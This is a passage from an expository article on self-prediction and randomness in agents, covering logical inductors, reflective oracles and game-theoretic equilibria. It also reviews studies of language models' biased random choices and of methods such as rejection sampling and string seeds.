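Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a person whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely the person thinks it is that, at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, they will give this very claim a probability below 80 percent. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, because their probability would then be above 80 percent, and becoming confident that it is false would make it true. This pushes their probability so close to 80 percent that they can't tell what the scanner will show.

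### How random the choices are

In the talk, Garrabrant says that the agent converges to choosing at random. The theorems guarantee something weaker. The main one, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Recurring Unbiasedness, concerns the average error of the prices on any selection of days. Give each day *i* a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to infinity, and let *tᵢ* be 1 if the agent goes left on day *i* and 0 if it goes right. An efficient program must be able to generate the weights, which may also depend continuously on past and present prices. Then the average error up to day *n*,

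Σ *wᵢ*(*Pᵢ*(*χᵢ*) − *tᵢ*) / Σ *wᵢ*,

has zero as a limit point, meaning that it comes as close to zero as we like on infinitely many days. Since the price approaches *p*, the frequency of lefts on the selected days has *p* as a limit point.

This rules out the predictable patterns that the counting self-models produced. If the agent with a threshold of one half alternated between left and right, we could give every even-numbered day a weight of 1 and every odd-numbered day a weight of 0. The agent would go left on every selected day, so the frequency of lefts would stay at 100 percent instead of returning to 50. The same argument rules out the pattern "right, right, left, left", the 2,048-move cycle, and every other sequence of choices that an efficient program could compute in advance.

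The agent goes left on every day when the price is below *p*, so selecting only those days would reveal a bias. The theorem doesn't apply to this selection, because its weight would jump from 1 to 0 as the price reached *p*.

The theorem also doesn't require the frequency of lefts to converge. The frequency might swing up and down forever, passing close to *p* on the way. Garrabrant pointed out, in answer to a question after the talk, that the agent could go left many times in a row. Its choices would then still be unpredictable in the inductor's sense, but unlike coin tosses, they would not be independent of one another.

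Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate such swings with a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some extremely distant digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't calculate the digits should give each sentence a probability of 50 percent. But each new cluster makes up at least 90 percent of the list so far, so the share of true sentences is at least 90 percent after a true cluster and at most 10 percent after a false one. The reasoner's probabilities look well calibrated only on the rare days when that share crosses 50 percent.

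Someone who could watch the agent could easily exploit a run of lefts like this. The traders may not be able to, because they see the history of prices but no up-to-date record of the choices. Working out a past choice may take them so long that even a long run might end before any trader learned it had begun. No polynomial-time program can compute every choice on the day the agent makes it, because a trader could then select the days when the agent goes left, which the theorem rules out.

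The guarantee is stronger when traders learn each result in time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the average error converges to zero on any suitable selection of days far enough apart for an efficient program to work out each result before the next selected day. On such a schedule, the frequency of lefts does converge to *p*. The gaps might have to be enormous. Using the coin only on days 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, for example, would give traders much longer to find out what the agent did than using it every day.

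These guarantees fall short of two standards of randomness. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency *p* if the fraction that are true converges to *p* on every selection of days the traders could make. Their theorem about self-referring sentences doesn't establish this, because it allows the fraction to oscillate forever. The choices also needn't be polynomial-time random in Nies and Stephan's sense, since the bettors in that definition see every earlier bit. During a long run of lefts, such a bettor could win a lot of money by betting that each choice would match the last.

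### Who can still predict the choice

Anyone who can compute the day's price precisely enough can predict the choice by checking which side of *p* it falls on. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this is easy after day *n* for someone with enough computing power. It requires no secret information, because the market is a deterministic program and anyone can run a copy.

Unlike a pseudorandom generator, which runs quickly but needs a secret seed, Garrabrant's coin has no seed, so an agent with complete access to its own code and memory has nothing further to discover. But the coin is unpredictable only to forecasters with less computing time than the market, so the agent has to spend more time on each choice than any observer it wants to surprise.

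This method takes too much computation to be a practical source of randomness. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. They also prove that no computable function can bound how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of the theorems it will eventually accept. With such a bound, a program could decide whether any sentence was provable by waiting that long and checking the sentence's price, but no program can decide this for every sentence. The proof doesn't specifically cover the prices for the agent's choices, but the theorem about those prices gives no time bound either, so the agent's first billion choices might follow an easily predictable pattern.

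Limited numerical precision is another obstacle. The prices have to keep approaching *p* without traders being able to tell whether a price is above or below it, so the market needs more and more digits. A machine that stored its forecasts in whole percentage points would repeat at least one forecast infinitely often, and the agent would make the same choice every time that forecast appeared. An observer who could read the forecasts would soon notice this pattern.

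Unlike these observers, the agent computes the price itself. Once it has the exact price, it needs only one comparison to know which way it will go. Yet the forecast it has just made, the best its self-model could produce, gives left a probability of about *p*. The agent can't improve that forecast by including the result of the comparison, because it would then compare the new forecast with *p* and might go the other way. A separate module could make the comparison and record the answer in a sealed forecast like the one described earlier. The agent's choice is therefore unpredictable to the self-model whose forecast it acts on, but not to every part of the agent.

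## Can perfect self-prediction be rescued by random answers?

Garrabrant's agent plays against its own forecast, but two separate programs can have the same problem. In Matching Pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each other's source code.

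The first player is in effect a forecaster that wins by naming the second player's choice, and the second is a contrary program that wins by choosing the opposite of what the first names. Suppose each could predict the other. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails. But the first can predict this too, so it will choose tails, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to choose heads. Starting from tails leads to a similar contradiction.

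If the players ran each other's code, they would fall into the same endless regress as a program that simulates itself.

A more powerful machine doesn't solve the problem. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question, even if no program could compute the answer. A halting oracle reports whether an ordinary program will ever finish, and a player with one could predict any ordinary program. But the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research center at Oxford, points out that the player couldn't predict an opponent that also had a halting oracle. The opponent could use its oracle to find out the prediction and then do the opposite.

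### An oracle that may toss a coin

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. It takes questions about machines that can toss coins and call the same oracle. The question *O*(*M*, *p*) asks whether machine *M* returns 1 with a probability greater than *p*, and the answer must follow two rules:

- If *M* returns 1 with probability above *p*, the oracle answers 1.
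- If *M* returns 1 with probability below *p*, the oracle answers 0.

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random with any odds. An oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every fraction *p* from 0 to 1 and every machine that is certain to finish and return 0 or 1.

Now consider a liar machine, which asks about itself and returns the opposite of the answer:

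*M* = 1 − *O*(*M*, *p*).

Let *r* be the probability that *M* returns 1. If *r* were above *p*, the oracle would always answer 1, so *M* would always return 0 and *r* would be 0, which isn't above *p*. If *r* were below *p*, the oracle would always answer 0, so *M* would always return 1 and *r* would be 1, which isn't below *p*. So *r* must equal *p*. Since *M* returns 1 exactly when the oracle answers 0, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 1 − *p*.

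For *p* = 0.5, the oracle tosses a fair coin and the machine returns 1 half the time. For *p* = 0.8, the oracle answers 1 20 percent of the time, and the machine returns 1 the other 80 percent.

The oracle can easily give consistent answers about one liar machine, but it has to answer questions about infinitely many machines, many of which query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some set of odds satisfies all the rules at once, using a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, Kakutani's allows a response to jump from one value to another as long as every value in between is permitted at the jump. The in-between values are permitted here because the oracle may randomize its answer when the probability is exactly *p*.

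There may be more than one solution. A machine that returns whatever *O*(*M*, 0.5) answers is consistent with an oracle that always answers 1, one that always answers 0, and one that tosses a fair coin. The machine is like the obedient agent discussed earlier, which makes any forecast of itself come true.

The oracle gives a machine perfect knowledge of its own odds. Before its final call, the liar machine with *p* = 0.8 could ask about other thresholds. The oracle would answer 1 at 0.75 and 0 at 0.875, and twenty such questions, each halving the remaining range, would determine the probability to within one in a million. A machine that always returns the same bit can learn that bit with a single question at 0.5.

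The oracle lets the liar machine predict the distribution of its outputs, but the machine still can't predict its next output. If it queries *O*(*M*, 0.8) once as a rehearsal and again for real, the two answers are independent and agree only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The rehearsal therefore predicts the output less accurately than always guessing that the machine will return 1, which is right 80 percent of the time.

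### How the players end up randomizing

An agent can use the oracle to choose whichever of two actions, 0 and 1, has the higher expected utility. Let *u*(0) and *u*(1) be those expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent uses a machine *E* that returns 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1) / 2,

and takes the action *O*(*E*, 1/2). The probability is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. For example, suppose action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. *E* then returns 1 with probability 37.5 percent, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the \$20. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may pick one at random, which costs the agent nothing.

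In Matching Pennies, let 1 mean heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If the second player chooses heads with probability *q*, the first player's expected utility is *q* for heads and 1 − *q* for tails, and the formula gives *q*. The first player therefore asks whether its opponent is more likely to choose heads than tails. If the first player chooses heads with probability *s*, the second player's formula gives 1 − *s*, so the second player asks whether its opponent is more likely to choose tails than heads.

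If *q* were above one half, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and *q* would be 0. If *q* were below one half, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and *q* would be 1. So *q* must be one half. The second player randomizes only if it is also indifferent, which requires *s* to be one half.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, with any number of players, the players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions follow its rules. Each player in Matching Pennies only tries to maximize its expected utility. It has no instruction to randomize, and its mixed strategy comes from the oracle's coin.

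The odds of that coin depend on the whole game. Suppose we make a match on heads worth twice as much to the first player as a match on tails, without changing the second player's payoffs. The first player is then indifferent only if the second chooses heads a third of the time. So the oracle must answer 1 to the second player's question a third of the time, even though the threshold in the question is still one half.

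When a game has several equilibria, each corresponds to a different reflective oracle, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. For example, two drivers who only want to choose the same side of the road can both go left, both go right, or each toss a fair coin.

### Where the coin comes from

Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle's random answers are independent of one another, even when the question is the same. Without this assumption, a single coin toss could determine the oracle's answers to both players in Matching Pennies. Each player would still choose heads half the time, but their choices would always match, so the first player would win every round.

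Computing the odds is a separate problem from tossing the coin. Fallenstein and colleagues construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the odds for an oracle that obeys its rules on a finite list of *n* questions. The questions must be about machines that make at most *B* calls each and ask only questions on the list, and the game has *n*(2*B* + 1) players. The liar machine needs three players. One represents the oracle, another copies its odds to stand in for the machine's call, and the third keeps the copy accurate. With *p* = 0.8, an ordinary program can solve this game and find that the oracle should answer 1 with 20 percent probability.

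The program then has to draw an answer with those odds, but the theory doesn't include a method for doing so. The program could use physical noise or a pseudorandom generator whose seed the liar machine can't read. Self-reference determines when the oracle must answer randomly and with what odds, but the randomness has to come from another source.

A logical inductor is deterministic, so anyone with enough computing time can predict an agent that uses it. Its probabilities only approach the threshold, whereas a reflective oracle's are exact from the first query. Even unlimited computing time doesn't help a machine predict the oracle's next random answer.

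We can compare the two more directly by building a predictor from the oracle. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that forecasts the next bit of a sequence by averaging over all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why the ordinary version can't predict itself. It needs a halting oracle to avoid getting stuck on programs that never finish, but it averages only over programs without one. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the machines it averages over.

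In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that such a predictor is calibrated on every sequence, as long as the test doesn't treat almost identical forecasts very differently. The proof shifts each of the predictor's forecasts slightly to correct a suspected bias. A machine with the oracle can make the shifted forecasts, so they belong to one of the hypotheses in the average. A lasting bias would let this hypothesis outperform the average without limit, but no hypothesis can outperform it by more than a fixed amount. For logical inductors, the corresponding theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero, unless the traders learn the results in time. Kusum's predictor always receives each outcome before it makes the next forecast.

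Suppose an agent like Garrabrant's uses this predictor as its self-model. The agent asks the oracle whether the forecast probability of left is above one half, then goes right if the answer is 1 and left if it is 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) shows that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities for any machine with access to the oracle. But whenever the forecast is above or below one half, it is off by more than 50 percentage points, because the agent is certain to take the action forecast as less likely. These errors must eventually stop, so from some point on the forecast is exactly one half. The oracle then answers at random, and the odds of each choice approach fifty-fifty because the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. A logical inductor's price stays close to the threshold but doesn't have to equal it, so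 its agent never needs random answers.

### Can a computer find the odds?

The first existence proof gave no method for finding the odds of a full reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that one such oracle is computable in the limit. This means a program can produce estimates that approach the oracle's odds for any question, but it can never tell how close they are.

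The program searches through tables of possible odds. At stage *k*, a table covers the first *k* questions, with odds in steps of 2⁻ᵏ. The program runs the machines in those questions for *k* steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and rejects the table if the results already break a rule. Otherwise, it extends the table to one more question with finer odds. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table. There are only finitely many tables at each stage, and at least one can be extended forever because a reflective oracle exists. The search therefore settles on a table for the first stage, then for the second, and so on, though nobody can tell when it has settled.

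No program can do better and calculate the odds to a known precision. If one could, a machine *M* could use it to estimate, to within a third, the odds that *O*(*M*, 1/2) returns 1. *M* could then return 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. *M* tosses no coins, so it always returns the same bit, and the oracle must answer with certainty. The estimate is therefore precise enough to reveal the oracle's answer, and *M* returns the opposite bit, which makes the oracle wrong. This argument does not apply to the finite lists in the last section because a machine that solved a game for a list containing itself would first have to analyze its own calculation, and would never finish.

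For a similar reason, a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. According to Leike and colleagues, its random answers remove enough information that no machine can use it to decide which programs finish.

### Learning to predict players who are also learning

So far, each player has had the other's code. A player without it could start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies its opponent might be using, and update it while watching the opponent play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who do this in a repeated game, and who maximize expected utility, eventually come close to playing a Nash equilibrium. Their result requires each prior to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do.

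This is hard to arrange because a player's best response to its beliefs may be a strategy that the other players think impossible. Leike and colleagues describe a simple case where the condition holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response is always another strategy of this kind. This is no longer true if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

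The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. The set of all computable strategies doesn't work, because a player that can learn every computable strategy generally isn't computable itself. Leike and colleagues instead use the set of strategies that a machine with a reflective oracle can follow, which includes every computable strategy. Machines with the oracle can also implement a suitable average over the set and a best response to that average, so both are in the set.

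Earlier theorems seemed to rule out such a solution. John Nachbar had shown that no set of strategies can meet several reasonable-looking conditions together. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that their set violates one of these conditions. It requires every random strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the random one has a reasonable chance of taking. Their counterexample is a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle about the *t*th machine on a list of all machines and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the set appears somewhere on the list, and in the round matching its position it takes an action that the random strategy never would.

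Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different problem. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, and adding a tiny random amount to each payoff almost certainly breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow arbitrary real-number payoffs, and that the oracle can make ties exact. When a machine might never finish, the oracle decides how to split the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. This slightly changes the players' beliefs, which can make the two options exactly equal. The reply works for the idealized theory, but a real machine that rounds its numbers has no comparable way to maintain a tie.

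Wyeth and colleagues also found that the 2016 paper hadn't fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied the proof. In repeated Matching Pennies, players who know the game and care mainly about the current round eventually choose heads about half the time.

This can fail if the players don't know what game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, and the second could do better. But under each player's prior, departing from its routine will probably mean never winning again, so both keep to their routines. Both priors contain a grain of truth, but the players never gather the evidence that would correct their beliefs. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling avoids this. A player using it picks a hypothesis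 at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, then picks again. If all the players do this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game.

### What remains open about self-prediction

Wyeth and colleagues apply the same methods to Self-AIXI, a single agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that plans ahead using Solomonoff-style predictions. Instead of searching for the best plan, Self-AIXI uses a self-model to predict its later actions, then takes the next action that looks best given those predictions. The self-model can learn to predict the agent only if the agent's actual strategy is among those the model includes. Earlier work assumed this without constructing an example, and Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle.

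An agent with consistent beliefs about itself might still choose badly. The argument that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as a full planner also requires, roughly, that an action the self-model doesn't expect won't leave the agent much further from optimal behavior. Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown that this condition holds for any particular set of strategies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues find that it fails for Solomonoff-style predictors.

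Meulemans and colleagues also object to how a reflective oracle fills in the missing probability of machines that never finish, because the values it fills in are arbitrary and affect the predictor's average. They propose an oracle that answers questions only about the forecasts of one universal predictor, which ignores the missing probability. Like a reflective oracle, it may answer at random when the forecast equals the threshold. But all agents using this oracle must share a prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues don't know whether the predictor is unique for a given prior.

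The results about games also require every player to use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate agents, since different oracles can give different answers about the same machine. They find it more sensible for one agent to use a single oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its surroundings. A self-modeling system could therefore meet this requirement more easily than separate agents could, but it would still need coin flips that its self-model can't predict.

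## Can language models choose at random when asked?

A reflective oracle needs a source of coin flips. A language model already has one in its sampler, which draws each token from the network's probabilities. If the network gave "heads" and "tails" 50 percent each, the sampler would act as a fair coin. But when someone asks a chatbot for a random choice, the network usually puts most of the probability on one answer, so the sampler usually picks that answer.

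In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, for random values in several formats. They made 200 separate requests per format at temperature 1, which leaves the network's probabilities unchanged.

| Request | Favorite answer | Share of answers | Entropy of the answers (bits) | Entropy of a uniform choice (bits) |
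|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | at most 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | at most 0.24 | 3.3 |
| Letter from A to Z | G | 47% | at most 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The upper limits on entropy follow from the favorite's share and the number of different answers. In the first row, only 15 of the 100 possible numbers appeared. If the 14 numbers other than 42 were equally common, entropy would reach its maximum of 1.6 bits, about the same as a fair choice among three numbers. Someone who always guessed 42 would be right 78 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent if all 100 numbers were equally likely.

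Ruling out a model's most common pick doesn't make its choices much more random. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42, it never did, but it picked 37 in 52 percent of its answers. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10 other than 7, it picked 3 in 71 percent.

Newer models differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 in all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, so its answers had no entropy. Gemini 3 Flash picked 42 in 91 percent of requests. GPT-5.4 did much better. Its most common answer, 73, made up only 11 percent of the total, and it gave 59 different numbers, compared with about 87 expected from 200 uniform draws.

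In 2023, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues showed that language models asked for random numbers don't produce a uniform distribution. In early 2025, Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 requests to six models in seven languages and found that the most common answers between 1 and 100 were 37, 47 and 73. Both studies counted answers, so they can't show how much of the bias comes from the network and how much from the sampler's settings.

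### How instruction tuning narrows the choice

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) avoids this problem by directly calculating the network's probability of answering with each number. The probability of answering 17 is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the probability that the reply then stops. Without the last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include replies that go on to become 17.

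Ansari compared 15 pairs of models. Each pair had a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and the same model after instruction tuning, the further training that turns it into an assistant. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model's choices were further from uniform. The table shows six of the pairs choosing a number from 1 to 30, where a uniform choice has 4.91 bits of entropy.

| Model | Entropy before tuning (bits) | Entropy after tuning (bits) | Favorite before | Favorite after |
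|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.83 | less than 0.01 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.07 | 0.07 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.94 | 0.31 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.85 | 2.70 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.86 | 3.74 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.82 | 4.61 | 17 | 17 |

The sampler's settings explain little of this. A common setting keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability and discards the rest. At temperature 1, this setting typically moved the distribution 3.5 percentage points further from uniform, while tuning moved it 11.5 to 83 points.

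A base model's favorite number is a poor predictor of the tuned model's favorite. Before tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less probability than a uniform choice would, and afterward it gave 17 more than 99.9 percent. Qwen3 1.7B favored 17 before tuning and almost never chose it afterward. An observer trying to predict a tuned model would learn more by asking it for a number once than by studying the base model.

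The tuned models do share some habits. They almost never choose the lowest or highest number in the range, which base models already choose less often than the numbers in between. They also avoid multiples of ten, which base models don't. People have similar tendencies. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka found that 28 percent of 1,770 people asked for a digit chose 7, and they conjectured that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, which rules out endpoints, even numbers and the midpoint. The tuned models fit this account only partly. They clearly prefer odd numbers only in the range from 1 to 100, they hardly avoid midpoints, and they avoid round numbers, which the account doesn't cover. Ansari considers it natural to suppose that tuning data passes on human habits, but can't test this because the data for these models isn't public.

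Jang and colleagues found more evidence that tuning is responsible. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested odds. OLMo 2's developers released a version of the model after each stage of training, and average error rose at every stage, from 24 percent for the base model to 44 percent for the finished assistant. Extra training on code did not raise error in Qwen2.5. The code-trained version had an error of 17 percent, compared with 20 percent for the base model and 54 percent for the instruction-tuned version.

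Jang and colleagues suggest the reason is how tuning rewards answers. If the reward depends on one answer at a time and 37 scores even slightly higher than 58, a model maximizes its reward by always answering 37. They propose rewarding groups of answers instead but haven't tested this.

### Stating the odds without following them

A model may process the odds it is given and still fail to follow them. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, and it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times, so it had processed the instruction but treated the likelier option as the correct answer.

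Raising the temperature can't realistically fix this. When asked for a 70/30 split, the network made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. By the temperature formula given earlier, reducing that ratio to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Without any instruction about the odds, the ratio was about 665 to 1, so asking for the split made the choice more predictable.

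The same model does much better if it can describe the distribution. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 draws, or for the probabilities themselves, the average error fell from 52 percent to 3 percent. But the lists still aren't random, because their order was almost the same in every reply and the coin flips mostly alternated between heads and tails. An onlooker can predict the next item even though the frequencies are right, as with the agent that counted its own choices.

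Reasoning through a correct method fails for a similar reason. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The numbers it wrote ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so following the method correctly always led to A.

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can draw from a wider variety of distributions. Its 448 problems include named distributions, short programs that print a random number, everyday situations such as counting faulty components, and lists to shuffle. A model answers each problem 100 times in separate conversations. A statistical test then compares its answers with 10,000 correct draws, and the model fails only if correct sampling would produce so large a mismatch less than once in 10,000 times. The standard is lenient, and an ordinary random number generator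 passes every problem.

The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 120B, passed on 33 percent of problems. GPT-5.4 passed on 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5 percent, while Qwen3.5 2B, a far smaller model, passed on 18 percent. When the test used only two answers per problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on 98 percent. Its individual answers are plausible, and the failure shows only across many answers to the same problem.

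Abaskohi and colleagues also tried letting four models reason before answering. Three improved by 1 to 4 percentage points. The fourth, Qwen3.5 35B, barely changed, although it considered a wider range of numbers while reasoning than it gave as answers. Raising the temperature helped Nemotron more. It passed 5 percent of the text and code problems at a temperature of 0.1 and 40 percent at 1.2.

An attacker can exploit predictable choices. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked three Gemini models to guard four servers by choosing one to inspect on each request. They told the models to inspect each server equally often because an attacker might learn their habits. An attacker facing a truly random guard would succeed 75 percent of the time, since the guard would inspect the attacked server one time in four. Over 1,024 requests, an attacker who always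 chose the least inspected server would have succeeded between 96.6 and 99.9 percent of the time, depending on the model.

### Giving the model a coin to accept or reject

If a model can't produce a random choice, it might still be able to adjust one that somebody else supplies. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapt a statistical method called rejection sampling for this purpose. Suppose we want a 1 with probability 30 percent and a 0 otherwise:

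1. Toss a fair coin to get a candidate, 0 or 1, and put it in the prompt along with the desired odds.
2. Ask the model whether to accept the candidate.
3. If the model rejects it, start again with a new toss. Otherwise, use the candidate as the answer.

The model should accept a candidate *x* with probability

*P*(*x*) / (*M* *Q*(*x*)),

where *P* gives the desired odds, *Q* gives the coin's odds, and *M* is the largest value of *P*/*Q*. Here *M* = 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so the model should accept every 0 and three out of seven 1s. Of 14 candidates, it would on average accept seven 0s and three 1s, which gives the required 30 percent.

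Xiao and colleagues tested 101 probabilities from 0 to 1. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B directly for a 0 or a 1, its frequencies were off by an average of about 20 percentage points. With rejection sampling, the average error fell to 6 points. The wording of direct requests also had a large effect on the error. A prompt that gave only the probability of a 1 produced an average error of 25 points, while one version that gave both probabilities produced an average error of 12.

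Some of the randomness still has to come from the model. In the example, it must accept a 1 three times out of seven, which is another biased coin flip. If it accepted every 1, the final frequency of 1s would be 50 percent, and if it rejected every 1, it would be 0. The coin supplies more of the randomness when the desired odds are close to even. For a fair coin flip, the model can accept every candidate, so all the randomness comes from the coin in the prompt.

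### Writing a random string first

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, propose a method that needs no outside coin. They tell the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. For example, suppose a model has to choose heads 30 percent of the time and writes "k7Qz":

1. It looks up the number that computers use for each character: 107, 55, 81 and 122.
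2. It adds them to get 365.
3. It divides by 10 and keeps the remainder, 5.
4. It answers heads if the remainder is 0, 1 or 2, and tails otherwise. Here the answer is tails.

The prompt doesn't specify a calculation, but Misaki and Akiba found that models often choose this one without being told to. For uneven odds, the models often use a more complex formula that also depends on the order of the characters.

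On this 30/70 task, GPT-4o answered tails every time when asked directly. Misaki and Akiba measured how far the answer frequencies were from 30/70, using a statistic that is zero for an exact match. Writing a string first reduced GPT-4o's score from 117 to 10, and DeepSeek-R1's from 70 to 1.5. An ordinary random number generator scored 1.9 with the same number of draws, so DeepSeek-R1's frequencies were about as accurate as those of real random choices.

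DeepSeek-R1 also played rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to exploit patterns. Only the programs could see the earlier moves. The model won about as often as it lost when it used the string method, and did worse when the prompt only told it to choose randomly.

The method works even if the model's strings are fairly predictable. Suppose that each character independently has a 70 percent chance of having an odd number, and that the choice depends on whether the total is odd or even. After *n* characters, the probability of an odd total differs from one half by

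½ × 0.4ⁿ.

The bias in the choice is 20 percentage points with one character, half a point with five and 0.005 points with ten. The characters' individual biases almost cancel out in the sum, as long as the model uses the whole string. In one case, Misaki and Akiba found that QwQ-32B based its choice on only part of a string, which brought the bias back. Small models, typically below 8 billion parameters, may also get the calculation wrong.

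### Where the string's randomness comes from

If the prompt and temperature stay the same, only the sampler can make a model's output vary, so the output can't contain more entropy than the sampler supplies.

Writing a string first gives sampling more chances to affect the result. When GPT-4o names a number directly, its network has already put most of the probability on 42. In the middle of a random string, many characters might be plausible, so each draw can add some entropy. If each of 20 characters added just half a bit, the string would contain 10 bits, while a coin flip needs only one. The calculation then turns this entropy into a single choice.

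At temperature zero, the sampler adds no randomness, so the same prompt should produce the same string, total and choice every time, apart from the rounding differences described earlier. Those differences rarely change a short answer. Ansari ran models on two computers that stored numbers in different formats, always taking the most likely token. The favorite number was the same in 117 of 125 comparisons.

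Misaki and Akiba ran an experiment at temperature zero in which a model wrote 100 strings one after another. The strings became harder to compress when the model reasoned for longer, and they conclude that reasoning alone can produce "high-entropy strings." This is true only if entropy means a lack of obvious patterns. The experiment measured how varied the strings were within one sequence, not whether a second run would produce different ones. Someone with the model and the prompt could repeat the calculation and predict every character. The model therefore acts as a pseudorandom generator with the prompt as its seed, and nobody has shown that this generator is secure.

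Above temperature zero, the network can't know the seed string before the sampler draws it, so it can't predict the choice it will calculate from that string. Once the string is in the reply, the network can calculate the choice before stating it, and so can anyone who reads the reasoning.

### Using an external randomizer

A model can also get its random number from outside. Gu and colleagues put a number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked Qwen3 models to convert it into a random digit. Models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test, while converting the number into a draw from a bell curve required at least 8 billion parameters. But when asked to invent a seed themselves, the models favored certain seeds, just as they favor certain numbers.

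Letting a model run code is more convenient but can fail in a less obvious way. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run programs. The models correctly called a standard random number function, but the results were the same from one request to the next, probably because the computing environment started the generator from the same seed each time. Telling the models to seed the generator from the clock solved this when they followed the instruction, though requests made at almost the same moment could still give similar results.

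### Following stated odds

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested separately whether models can follow odds they are given and whether they can work out the right odds in a game. Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three models with public weights. In the first task, the prompt gave two options and the probability of each, with nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent.

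When the models reasoned before answering, they almost always chose the more likely option. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so every time the odds were uneven, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. Reasoning made some models less accurate. Qwen3.8's average error was 9 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18 when it reasoned first.

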